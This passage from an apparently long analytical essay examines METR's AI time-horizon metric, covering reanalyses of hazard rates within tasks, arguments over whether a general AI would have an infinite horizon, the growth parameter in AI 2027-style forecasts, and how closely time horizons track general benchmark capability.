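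Zhao proves that if the results across tasks follow a Weibull curve with shape κ, then k can be any number greater than or equal to κ, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. A κ of 0.6 is therefore compatible with hazard rates that fall (k = 0.6), stay constant (k = 1) or rise quickly (k = 3). In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard rate and varied only the difficulty, and the fitted κ was 0.53. So Hamilton's low values of κ do not establish that hazard rates fall.

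### What repeated runs add

METR ran each model several times on each task, and Zhao uses these repetitions to estimate k. If an agent completes a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then two runs both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent in the formula above, and so does making the task 2<sup>1/k</sup> times as long. Two runs should therefore both succeed on tasks of length t as often as one run succeeds on tasks of length 2<sup>1/k</sup>t.

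If hazard rates are constant, 2<sup>1/k</sup> is 2. In the example with two kinds of task, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.90² and 0.37². This is 48%, the same as the chance of completing a two-hour task once. Other values of k give other lengths:

| Hazard rate within a task | k | Two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a task of |
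|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.5 | 4 hours |
| Constant | 1 | 2 hours |
| Rising | 2 | 1.4 hours |
| Each task always or never succeeds | No finite value | 1 hour |

The estimate of k is larger when runs of the same task agree more often. At the extreme, where each task either always succeeds or always fails, a second run adds no risk because it always has the same result as the first.

On METR's original suite, GPT-5 was as likely to succeed on two tasks of a given length as on one task about 1.23 times as long (95% interval 1.09 to 1.45). That factor is well below the 2 that constant hazard rates imply. The other four models with horizons of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's fit to this suite also had intervals entirely below 2. If Zhao's assumptions hold, the average hazard rate of these five models does not stay constant or fall during a task.

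Results on the expanded suite are less consistent. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten models with long horizons had intervals entirely below 2. When Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, none of the ten did. Across both suites, no model's interval was entirely above 2 in any of the analyses that Zhao counts as evidence. These analyses therefore show no sign that hazard rates fall within tasks, and some evidence that they rise.

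This conclusion depends on several assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data. One is that runs of the same task are independent. Runs launched together might all fail because of the same server problem, so they would agree more often than independent runs. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches. On the original suite, all five models still had intervals below 2. On the expanded suite, only five models had enough such pairs, and three of those had intervals below 2.

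Zhao also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that METR's choice of which tasks to rerun does not distort the comparison, and that METR's type of curve describes the overall results. Errors in the human times could also matter, but if they are random errors around the true times, they make the hazard rate seem to rise less than it does, so they would not account for the result.

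The last assumption matters most for the question of length. Interpreting k as a change within a task requires assuming that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. METR observed each task at only one length, so we can't test this with its data. Without the assumption, a k above 1 means only that the chance of failure grows more than proportionally with human time. That could be because errors build up, or because longer tasks require things that are disproportionately hard for an AI.

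A missing skill could produce the same pattern without any buildup of errors, because a model that lacks the skill fails every run of any task that requires it. This may be why GPT-5 always completed some tasks of around two hours and always failed others. Zhao accepts that the data fit both explanations and that better statistics can't distinguish between them.

### How much difficulty varies at the same length

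Drew Nguyen and Fithian measured agreement between runs for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if each run's result depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human. Something about each task other than its length therefore has a large effect on whether a model succeeds.

They also estimated how hard each task is for AI by combining the results of all 26 models. The estimated difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, each doubling of human time adds roughly the same amount of difficulty, as METR's curve assumes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than METR's type of curve, mainly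 for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The flat stretch is hard to explain if length alone causes failure. With a constant hazard rate, a model that completes 90% of 2-minute tasks should complete about 21% of 30-minute tasks, because they are 15 times as long and 0.9<sup>15</sup> is 0.21. If failure depends on difficulty instead, tasks of nearly equal difficulty should have nearly equal success rates. However, these are different tasks, and the 30-minute ones may be easier per minute, perhaps because people spend more of the time learning what the model already knows.

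Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's overall ability on the suite, using a scale of difficulty without converting it to human time. After a simple rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's published time horizons, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons were. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of growing ability at software tasks, even if measuring it in minutes and hours is misleading in places.

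*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) estimates how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for AI. A task that is one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 22, so a 10-minute task can be as hard as an average task of more than three and a half hours.

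Part of this spread comes from errors in the human times. METR estimates that one standard deviation of error is a factor of about 2.2 when one person has completed the task while timed, and about 2.9 when METR estimated the time itself. Both factors are well below 4.7, so measurement error probably does not account for most of the spread.

The spread in difficulty complicates 80% horizons in particular, because an 80% success rate can mean either the chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length or the average chance over all tasks of that length. The average over all tasks is lower, because if a model completes the typical one-hour task 80% of the time, an easier task can raise its chance by at most 20 percentage points, but a harder one can lower it by up to 80. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for typical tasks and about 48 seconds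 when averaging over all tasks, while METR's figure was 15 minutes.

Moss argued that the average over all tasks matters more in practice, and that METR had overstated 80% horizons roughly tenfold by treating every task of a given length as equally hard. Kwa and the statistician Alexander Barry, who also works with METR, disagreed in comments on Moss's post. They argued that METR's horizons already reflect much of the variation in difficulty, because METR fits its curve to every task at each length, including the unusually hard ones. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's horizons as applying to typical tasks, but did not agree that they are proper averages over all tasks.

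Barry's statistical model, which also averages over tasks, gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's horizons were so much shorter because Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. That seems a plausible reason for part of the gap, but neither tested it. Until someone does, 80% horizons depend heavily on the choice of statistical model, which is a reason to be cautious about using them to decide which tasks to give an AI.

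### Lengthening one task at a time

To separate length from difficulty, researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths. Zhao proposes creating nested versions of a task, in which each shorter version is the beginning of the longer ones, and running each version many times. An eight-hour project could have versions that end after one, two and four hours, if a program can check the work at each of those points.

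Suppose an agent completes the one-hour version of a task 80% of the time. If its hazard rate is constant, it should complete the two-hour version 64% of the time. A lower rate would mean the second hour is riskier than the first, and a higher rate would mean it is safer. The researchers would have to make this comparison separately for each task before averaging. If they pooled the tasks first, easy tasks would again make up most of the runs that got past the first hour, and the second hour would look safer than it is.

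The second hour could be riskier because its work is harder or because the hour before makes the agent do worse. To tell these apart, researchers could also start some runs at the beginning of the second hour, with correct first-hour work already in place. If the agent fails just as often in these runs, the second hour's work is harder. If it fails less often, working through the first hour makes it less reliable. Zhao also suggests inserting errors into some runs to measure how much a mistake raises the chance of further mistakes and how often the agent recovers.

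This takes many more runs than METR usually does. With six runs of a task, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of 16 percentage points, about as large as the gap between 80% and 64%. With 400 runs, it falls to two points. Researchers could use fewer runs per task if they had nested versions of many tasks.

For simple tasks, step-counting experiments such as those by Hou, Zhou and colleagues already come close to this design, and their results mostly suggest rising hazard rates. But those tasks repeat one operation, so the results are weak evidence about a software project whose later stages involve different work.

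Tests with more realistic tasks have so far only partly controlled for difficulty. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), an environment for testing AI assistants, compared long and short tasks within the same family. Across 120 tasks in six families, the average success rate of eight models was 43 percentage points lower on the longest tasks in a family than on the shortest (95% interval 29 to 58). The comparison removes differences between families, but the long tasks in a family may still be harder in other ways, and the paper notes that the result does not prove that length causes failure.

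Wang and colleagues came closer by extending a baseline task in controlled steps. However, each step added nested subgoals or decisions that depend on earlier results, so the task became harder to plan as well as longer.

Records of single runs have the same weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites repeated runs of a benchmark for agents that use software tools. After an agent departed from the standard sequence of tool calls, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it, even after controlling for the model and the task. This is consistent with errors causing more errors, but the errors were not randomly assigned, so the runs with errors may have been harder from the start. The same paper describes a method for predicting failure that works on pooled runs largely because it compares different tasks. Early in a run, it barely predicted which attempts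 at the same task would fail.

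## The argument that a general enough AI has no length limit

Suppose an AI reliably completes tasks that take a professional ten years. At the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported, its time horizon would take 28 months to double four more times and reach 160 years. But it is unclear what the AI would still have to learn in those months. Anyone who can plan a ten-year project, carry it out and correct their mistakes seems to have the abilities a longer one requires. According to this argument, the horizon must therefore stop doubling at some point and jump to infinity.

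The March 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can complete every task that expert humans can, with a success rate of at least X%, then its success rate never falls below X% at any task length, so its X% horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential. The paper adds that an infinite horizon would not make an AI capable of everything, since the scale covers only tasks that humans can do.

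METR's version follows from a definition of general AI. The ten-year version is the empirical claim that longer tasks require few skills that shorter ones don't. Either version could be right even if the other is wrong.

### Matching people at every length

METR's paper uses an idea from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who calls an AI a one-month AGI if it outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month to do a task. More generally, a t-AGI outperforms most such people given time t. A fully general AI would be a t-AGI for every t, so on this scale it would have no length limit by definition.

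However, METR does not compare the AI's success rate with people's when it calculates a time horizon. The people METR timed completed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so an AI that matched their success rate at every length would have a 50% horizon of about 90 minutes. METR encouraged people to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, so their success rate understates human ability. Even so, an AI that matches people at every length has an infinite horizon only if people's success rates stay high at every length.

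Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, avoids this problem by assuming a stronger AI. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview published in August 2026, he expects that some AI will eventually be very likely to finish almost any task before the best human would. Its success rate would then probably be close to 100% at every length. This is plausible, but the conclusion now depends on an AI far better than people, and an AI can be general without being that good.

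An AI's time horizon could also become infinite because of how the scale works, without any sudden change in what the AI can do. If we rated a chess program by how many seconds per move a grandmaster needs to beat it, the rating would rise as programs improved and become infinite once no amount of time was enough. The first program with an infinite rating might be only slightly better than the one before it.

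### Tasks that most people fail

METR's method counts only the times of people who succeeded, which works fairly well for a two-hour task but makes less sense for a task of several years. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem after about seven years of work, so the method would count the proof as a seven-year task, even though skilled mathematicians had been failing to prove it for more than three centuries. If an AI failed at a comparable problem, it would be misleading to say that it can't do what people do in seven years. The seven years also leave out the decades of other people's results that Wiles built on.

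A finite horizon might already be superhuman, because most people who start a very ambitious ten-year project probably never finish it. An AI that completed half of the tasks that took successful people ten years could therefore be better than any individual expert, so general AI could arrive without an infinite horizon.

The same thing can happen with short tasks. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, imagines tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. If an AI succeeds at 30% of them, METR's method puts its 50% horizon below one hour, although nearly everyone would do worse. Lifland prefers to define a task's length as the time it would take someone typical for that kind of work, assuming that this person always finishes eventually, if only by trying every possible strategy. Every task then has a length in principle, but for a problem like Fermat's Last Theorem it could be thousands of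 years, and no one could measure it.

### Skills that only long tasks require

The empirical claim is easiest to understand by sorting skills by the task length at which each starts to matter. Many, such as knowing a programming language, matter even in tasks that take minutes. Fewer start to matter only when a task takes days, and tasks longer than several years may require no new ones. If an AI can only do tasks up to some length, called its horizon, it presumably lacks a skill that longer tasks require. As the horizon grows, fewer such skills remain. An AI that acquires skills at a steady rate would therefore double its horizon faster and faster, and would have no length limit once it had acquired them all.

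Lifland argues that moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many separate pieces of knowledge, while moving from 100-year to 500-year tasks mostly takes a small improvement in what Lifland calls long-horizon agency. This includes noticing mistakes, breaking a problem into parts and recognizing when an approach isn't working. These skills help with many kinds of task, and at many points within each task, so a small improvement has a large effect. Lifland admits having had trouble turning this intuition into a formally sound argument.

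One weakness is that the list treats a skill as something an AI either has or lacks. An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes might learn to repair 95%, then 97.5%. Each improvement halves the errors that remain and so roughly doubles the horizon, but the horizon always stays finite. The skills for long tasks may also take longer to learn, because examples of year-long projects are scarce and an AI that practices on them has to wait a long time to find out whether it succeeded.

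The available evidence covers tasks of at most a few weeks, so it can't show whether new demands stop appearing once tasks take several years. At shorter lengths, new demands have kept appearing, such as the need for judgment in METR's latest tasks. If they became steadily rarer as tasks got longer, each tenfold increase in the horizon would be easier than the last, but Nguyen and Fithian found that progress gets harder beyond 30 minutes. New demands might become rarer only at greater lengths, though.

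Lifland's view predicts that as models get better at long-horizon agency, their success rates on long tasks will catch up with those on short ones. Testers can check this by seeing whether METR's fitted curves become flatter. Lifland said in the interview that this did not seem to be happening yet, which is weak evidence against the view because estimates of these slopes are so noisy.

### Mistakes that no one can repair

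An agent with every necessary skill might still occasionally make a mistake it can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of some data. A common objection is that any risk of such a mistake, however small, makes an infinite horizon impossible, because the mistake becomes almost certain over a long enough task.

This is correct if the risk is constant. An agent with a 1% risk per year, for example, has an 80% horizon of 22 years. Defenders of the objection add that no known method reduces the risk to exactly zero. But the horizon can be infinite without zero risk if the error probabilities have a small enough sum, as in the step-counting examples with an error rate of 1/t². Suppose the risk is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that. The risk never reaches zero, but the yearly risks never add up to more than 20%. The agent therefore completes tasks of any length at least 80%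 of the time, so its 80% horizon is infinite.

It is much less clear that a real agent could make its risk fall like this. Stricter and stricter voting among copies of a model would achieve it only if the copies had no blind spots in common. People presumably can't make their risk fall this way either, so an AI could be better than people at problems of every length and still have a finite horizon.

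Speed can partly compensate for mistakes. An AI that works 100 times as fast as a person can attempt a task 100 times before the person finishes once. If the attempts are independent and the AI can recognize a success, a 1.6% chance of success per attempt gives it an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. For the agent with a 1% risk per year, this would extend the 80% horizon from 22 years to about 410. The horizon would still be finite, because the chance of success per attempt keeps falling as the task gets longer.

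So how fast the horizon grows depends partly on why models fail at long tasks now. If they mostly lack the necessary skills, the horizon could rise very quickly once they learn them, until mistakes become the main limit. If they already fail mostly through mistakes, the horizon will grow only as fast as their reliability improves. The reanalyses of METR's data don't yet show which is true.

### Work that can't be handed over

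A different objection concerns memory. Suppose someone leaves after spending five years cataloging the letters in an archive. A capable stranger can read the instructions, look at the finished entries and continue the next day. An AI could likewise do such work for as long as necessary by passing notes to new copies of itself.

Other work is much harder to hand over. Someone who has spent five years building a company's software knows why each part is the way it is, which customers rely on its quirks, and which fixes have already failed. These facts depend on one another, and a model can't have learned them from the internet because they are specific to one company. It has to fit them into its context window. People take in an unfamiliar situation more slowly than models do, but they keep improving for months. If this view is right, a model could have no length limit on work it can hand over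 but a fairly short limit on work it can't.

METR's paper reports a small experiment in which outside contractors fixed problems in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR also gave five such problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their success was consistent with their time horizons when METR measured problem length by the contractors' times, but worse than expected when it used the maintainers' times. So the models did about as well as skilled newcomers. This evidence is only suggestive, because it covers five problems and three models from 2024. Newer models can also read far more of a company's files before they start.

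A transformer could try to keep all the text in its context, but ten times as much text can take up to a hundred times as much computation. People manage ten-year projects without anything like this increase, so it comes from one design and not from long work in general. Notes can also help, but a growing company is harder to summarize than a Sudoku grid, because the model has to choose what to write down before it is clear what will matter.

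People also have to hand work over when a project outlasts a human lifetime. A 160-year project would need several changes of staff, though successors may spend years working beside the people they replace. A limit on accumulated knowledge would therefore matter most for projects of months to decades. The original argument could still be partly right, since an AI that had mastered ten-year projects of this kind would already have overcome most of the problem.

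### Does an infinite end point mean faster growth?

Even if a general AI would have an infinite horizon, the horizon's growth may not be about to speed up. The argument for faster growth assumes that general AI will arrive at some date and concludes that the horizon must be infinite by then, so it can't be evidence that the date is near. Someone who expected general AI to arrive with a one-month horizon should expect it later if they come to believe that it requires an infinite one.

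The horizon could also double at a steady pace until shortly before the end, then suddenly accelerate. Lifland finds this implausible and expects a gradual acceleration, but his reasons come from the claim about skills, not from the definition of general AI. METR's paper assumed steady doubling in its own forecast and gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for the first AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks.

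### One number in a forecast

The dispute matters most for forecasts that extend METR's trend. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI far surpasses people within a few years, along with a model of when this might happen. It released a new version, the AI Futures model, in December 2025. Both models use a growth parameter, d, which is the progress needed for each doubling of the horizon divided by the progress needed for the previous one. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress, and if d is 0.92, each takes 8% less than the last.

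The forecasters measure progress by effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. The effect of d is easier to see in calendar time. If the first doubling takes T months, all later ones together with it take T + Td + Td² + …, which adds up to T/(1 − d) when d is below 1. The horizon becomes infinite at that point. For example, suppose an AI has a 16-hour horizon, its next doubling takes four months, and a working year has about 2,000 hours:

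| Growth parameter | Time until a one-year horizon | Time until a 1,000-year horizon | Time until an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 months | 68 months | Never |
| 0.99 | 27 months | 63 months | 400 months |
| 0.92 | 22 months | 38 months | 50 months |

The one-year horizon arrives at a similar time in all three rows, so we will learn little from the next few doublings about which row is right. The dates for an infinite horizon differ widely. In the AI Futures model with its default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

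Thomas Kwa makes a similar complaint in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the value of the growth parameter, d, which alone can move the model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than the AI. Kwa built a simpler model that leaves out d, has 8 parameters instead of 33, and assumes no acceleration of the horizon. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is still 2032, so early dates do not depend on the infinite-horizon argument, although Kwa describes the parameter values as educated guesses.

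Critics of the original *AI 2027* model pointed out that many curves fit the past data, and that the forecasters had little justification for giving accelerating growth a weight of 45%. They also noticed that in the model, the present horizon has no effect on when the horizon becomes infinite. In the last row of the table, this takes 50 months whether the AI starts at 16 hours or 16 nanoseconds. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings are harder at shorter horizons. With d at 0.92, an AI that started at 7.5 minutes would need about seven months for its first doubling instead of four. This makes the model consistent but relies on the assumed curve being right over the whole range.

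The forecasters also corrected several mistakes, some of which the critics had found. These changes moved one version's median date for a superhuman coder, a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, from August 2027 to November 2029. The forecasters still defended acceleration, and decided that 45% had been too low. Lifland gives acceleration 90% in the interview with AXRP.

Lifland says the original model set d to 0.9 because that seemed roughly reasonable. For the newer model, Lifland estimated how hard doublings would be at different lengths, without looking at what the estimates implied for d, and then chose a value that roughly matched, giving only a little weight to the fit to past data. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could just as legitimately put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland answered that forecasts will depend on intuition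 until people find a trend they can agree on how to extend.

The forecasters have since relied less on the argument. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the horizon seemed to be doubling faster than before. But in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. According to the update, this was because disagreement about acceleration leads to vastly different predictions, and because it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

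The simplest uplift model assumes that the gain from AI (the uplift minus 1) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If an automated coder required an uplift of 32 instead, it would arrive only about four months later, so disagreement about the required uplift matters far less than disagreement about the required time horizon.

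The present uplift is less certain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly a lower bound, while employees in an April 2026 Anthropic survey estimated about 4. Starting from 1.04 would lengthen the 21 months to about 44. This uncertainty is large, but better measurements of how fast programmers work could reduce it, whereas no one can yet test a model on a 160-year task.

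## Comparisons across models: is success on long tasks separate from general capability?

AI models have become better at long tasks over the same years in which they became better at almost everything else. If success on long tasks is just one more result of a general rise in ability, testers could learn most of what they need from short, cheap tests. If it is a separate ability, a model could do well on those tests and still fail at long work. "Separate" can mean at least three things:

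| Meaning | Long-task success is separate if |
|---|---|
| Statistical | models with equal general capability differ in how fast their success falls with length |
| Causal | training can change success on long tasks while success on short ones stays the same |
| Predictive | success on short tasks does not forecast success on long ones |

Two abilities can be correlated and still be improved separately. Among children aged 6 to 12, reading and arithmetic scores rise together, mostly because both improve with age and schooling. A child's reading score therefore predicts their arithmetic score fairly well, but a teacher can spend a month on reading and improve only reading.

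### One score from many benchmarks

A general capability factor is the single score that best summarizes a model's results across many benchmarks. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it 88%.

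Most models have results on only a few benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues estimated the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If one model took only an easy test and another took only a hard one, the scores of a third model that took both show how much the tests differ in difficulty.

A single number can summarize a model's general capability fairly well because benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order. Even for benchmarks from different categories, such as math and coding, the median is 0.68.

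### How closely time horizons follow the score

Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of METR time horizon, using about 60% of the models with measured horizons, then tested the line on the rest. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85). For the 18 single benchmarks with enough data, the median share was 62%.

When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points on the index's published scale and GPT-5 has 150, so their horizons should differ by about four doublings. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists METR horizons of 11 and 203 minutes for these two models, which is about four doublings.

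Two people used such scores to forecast the time horizons of Claude Mythos Preview before METR published any. Donahue used benchmark results developers reported, and *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* used scores read off a plot Anthropic published.

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Donahue's forecast | about 16 hours | 2.7 hours |
| Forecast from Anthropic's index | 40 hours | 5.5 hours |
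| METR's estimate | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

Both forecasts were within a factor of two of the 80% horizon, and METR's estimate of the 50% horizon is too uncertain to show which forecast was more accurate. General benchmark scores therefore predict time horizons well.

But the close fit is due in large part to the wide range of models. METR's horizons cover models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to those released in 2026, and Epoch AI warns that models so far apart in time will rank the same way on almost any benchmark. The children's scores would also agree less closely if the children were all the same age.

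Comparing models of the same age is harder because there are few of them and their horizons are uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day. Donahue gives them similar capability scores, 177 and 174, but METR's horizons for them were 12 hours and 5.8 hours. Much of that gap may come from Claude Opus 4.6 being especially good at one kind of problem, rather than at long tasks in general. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five research problems on which it had done unusually well. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%.

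### Do models differ in how fast success falls?

*Safetywashing* offers a way to test whether any benchmark measures more than general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) applied it to safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, put the benchmarks on a common scale, and found the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. This sum, the first principal component, captured 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark.

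Ren and colleagues count a correlation below 0.4 as low. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark with a similar value is hard to distinguish from them. MT-Bench, which rates how helpful a model is in conversation, reached 0.79.

Time horizons would easily fail this test of distinctness, but they are the wrong measure to test. If all models attempt the same tasks and METR fits curves with the same slope for all of them, a model's horizon depends only on its average success rate, with the tasks weighted as in the fit. A model that fails mostly on short tasks then gets the same horizon as one that fails mostly on long tasks, if their averages are equal. METR's standard method lets the slopes differ, but *How to game the METR plot* suggests that horizons probably still add little information beyond accuracy.

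The better test is to correlate capability with the slope, which is how fast success falls as tasks get longer. But researchers can hardly detect differences in slope between models on METR's suite. METR found that one shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes, and Drew Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of 12 measures.

The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon also reflects the slope. In the METR figures that Donahue lists, the 50% horizon rose from 7 minutes for GPT-4o to 350 minutes for GPT-5.3 Codex. For all the models released between them, the ratio stayed between 4 and 8, with no clear trend. It was 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, but that figure depends heavily on a few surprising failures on short tasks.

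*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds that slopes have become flatter over time, so success on long tasks is catching up. But release date accounts for only about 30% of the variation in slope, even among OpenAI's models. The post suggests that developers try to improve overall performance and will accept a slightly worse slope for better results elsewhere.

A low correlation between slope and capability would not prove that the two are separate either, because random error in the slopes also lowers the correlation. Researchers would first have to show that a model's slope is repeatable, for example by estimating it separately from two halves of the tasks. If the two estimates disagree, we can learn little about the model from its slope.

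### What short tests and averages hide

Suppose models A and B both complete 90% of tasks with 10 steps. Model A makes an error on about 1% of steps. Model B misunderstands one task in ten at the start, but otherwise makes only one error in 10,000 steps. On tasks with 1,000 steps, B succeeds 82% of the time and A almost never. Model C is like B but misunderstands 18% of tasks. If nine tenths of a benchmark's tasks have 10 steps and the rest have 1,000, the results are:

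| Model | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.003% | 81% |
| B | 90% | 82% | 89% |
| C | 82% | 74% | 81% |

A tester can't tell A from B by their scores on the short tasks, or A from C by the average. If the tester also recorded where each run went wrong, they could tell A from B even on the short tasks, because A's errors would be spread over all ten steps and nearly all of B's would come at the start.

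Studies that vary the length of a single task find similar patterns in real models. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, had nine older models follow a hidden chain, where each tool call reveals the next link. Three of them were perfect on chains of two and four steps:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
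| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |

Results on the short chains did not predict the differences at eight steps. But GPT-4o mini is a weaker model overall, so a capability index might have predicted its early failure. The other two models are closer in capability, and the small differences between them could be due to chance, since, judging by the percentages, each model had only about 15 runs at each length. So short tests can fail to predict success on long tasks even if that success is not statistically separate from general capability.

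An average across models can be misleading. Mittal's mean step accuracy is 61%, which would give a 2% success rate after eight steps, but Mittal projects 42%, presumably by averaging separate forecasts for strong and weak models.

*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on three tasks with 5 to 50 steps. On the task of tracking seven changing variables, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek had nearly the same average success rate (30% and 31%) and nearly the same fitted accuracy per step. But Gemini succeeded more often than DeepSeek with 5 or 10 steps (54% against 34%) and less often with 30 to 50 steps (15% against 24%).

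Their results are also evidence against a single general ability to handle length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini and DeepSeek all had a step accuracy of about 93% when they tracked objects on a grid. With the seven variables, Claude reached 98.7% and the other two about 95%. If the models differed in one general ability, Claude should have had a similar advantage on the grid.

Some kinds of work hardly get harder as they get longer. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which sorts agent tasks by human working time, models scored 0.81 on both short and long document-processing tasks, but their scores on software tasks fell sharply as the tasks got longer. The paper also reports that Llama 4 Maverick fell from eighth place on short tasks to last among the paid models on the longest ones. The change in rank is small, but its success rate fell from 40% to zero, while the much smaller Mistral Nemo still succeeded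 on 22%.

### What changes long-task success alone

In small models, training can change success on long problems without changing success on short ones. For example, ten addition models that were all perfect at their training lengths differed widely on 100-digit sums. The evidence for large commercial models is less direct because developers change many things at once between releases.

The software around a model can also change how fast success falls as tasks get longer, without any training. In three of Mittal's tasks, each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 when the model was given its full history, and by 0.50 when it was given only a summary and its latest messages. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes failure. That conclusion is too strong, because the shorter history also left out information the model might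 have needed.

A model may also fail at long work for reasons that have little to do with length. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents run a simulated business for 500 days. When the simulation was cut to 50 days and agents were told to maximize their cash over that period, no model tested ended with more money than it started with. Training that improved only long-range planning would probably not have fixed this.

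General benchmark data offer weak evidence that developers can improve some abilities separately from general capability. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns that remain after removing the general factor. The largest, which is barely distinguishable from noise, separates models good at agent tasks from models good at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's models are at the agent end, which matches the company's priorities.

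This pattern seems to reflect the kind of work more than a separate ability for long work, even though agent tasks are often long. GPT-5 is at the opposite end of the pattern, yet in August 2025 its METR horizon was twice that of Claude Opus 4.1, which was released in the same week.

The same article describes two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything, or developers may work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. A developer could neglect long tasks and still make progress on everything else only under the second explanation.

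### Compute as a common cause

Computing power could raise general capability and time horizons together. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, propose a model in which the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then in the long run

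growth rate of the horizon = γ(1 + r) × growth rate of compute.

Here γ is the effect of training compute on the horizon, and r is how strongly experimental compute improves algorithms. The paper gives γ = 0.454 and r = 0.95 in an appendix. With these values, ten times as much compute makes the horizon 7.7 times as long. Training compute contributes a factor of 2.8, and better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.7.

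If compute grew half as fast, the horizon would too. OpenAI's spending plans imply slower compute growth from about 2028, which in this model delays a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033 at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The model assumes that researchers, human or AI, can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute.

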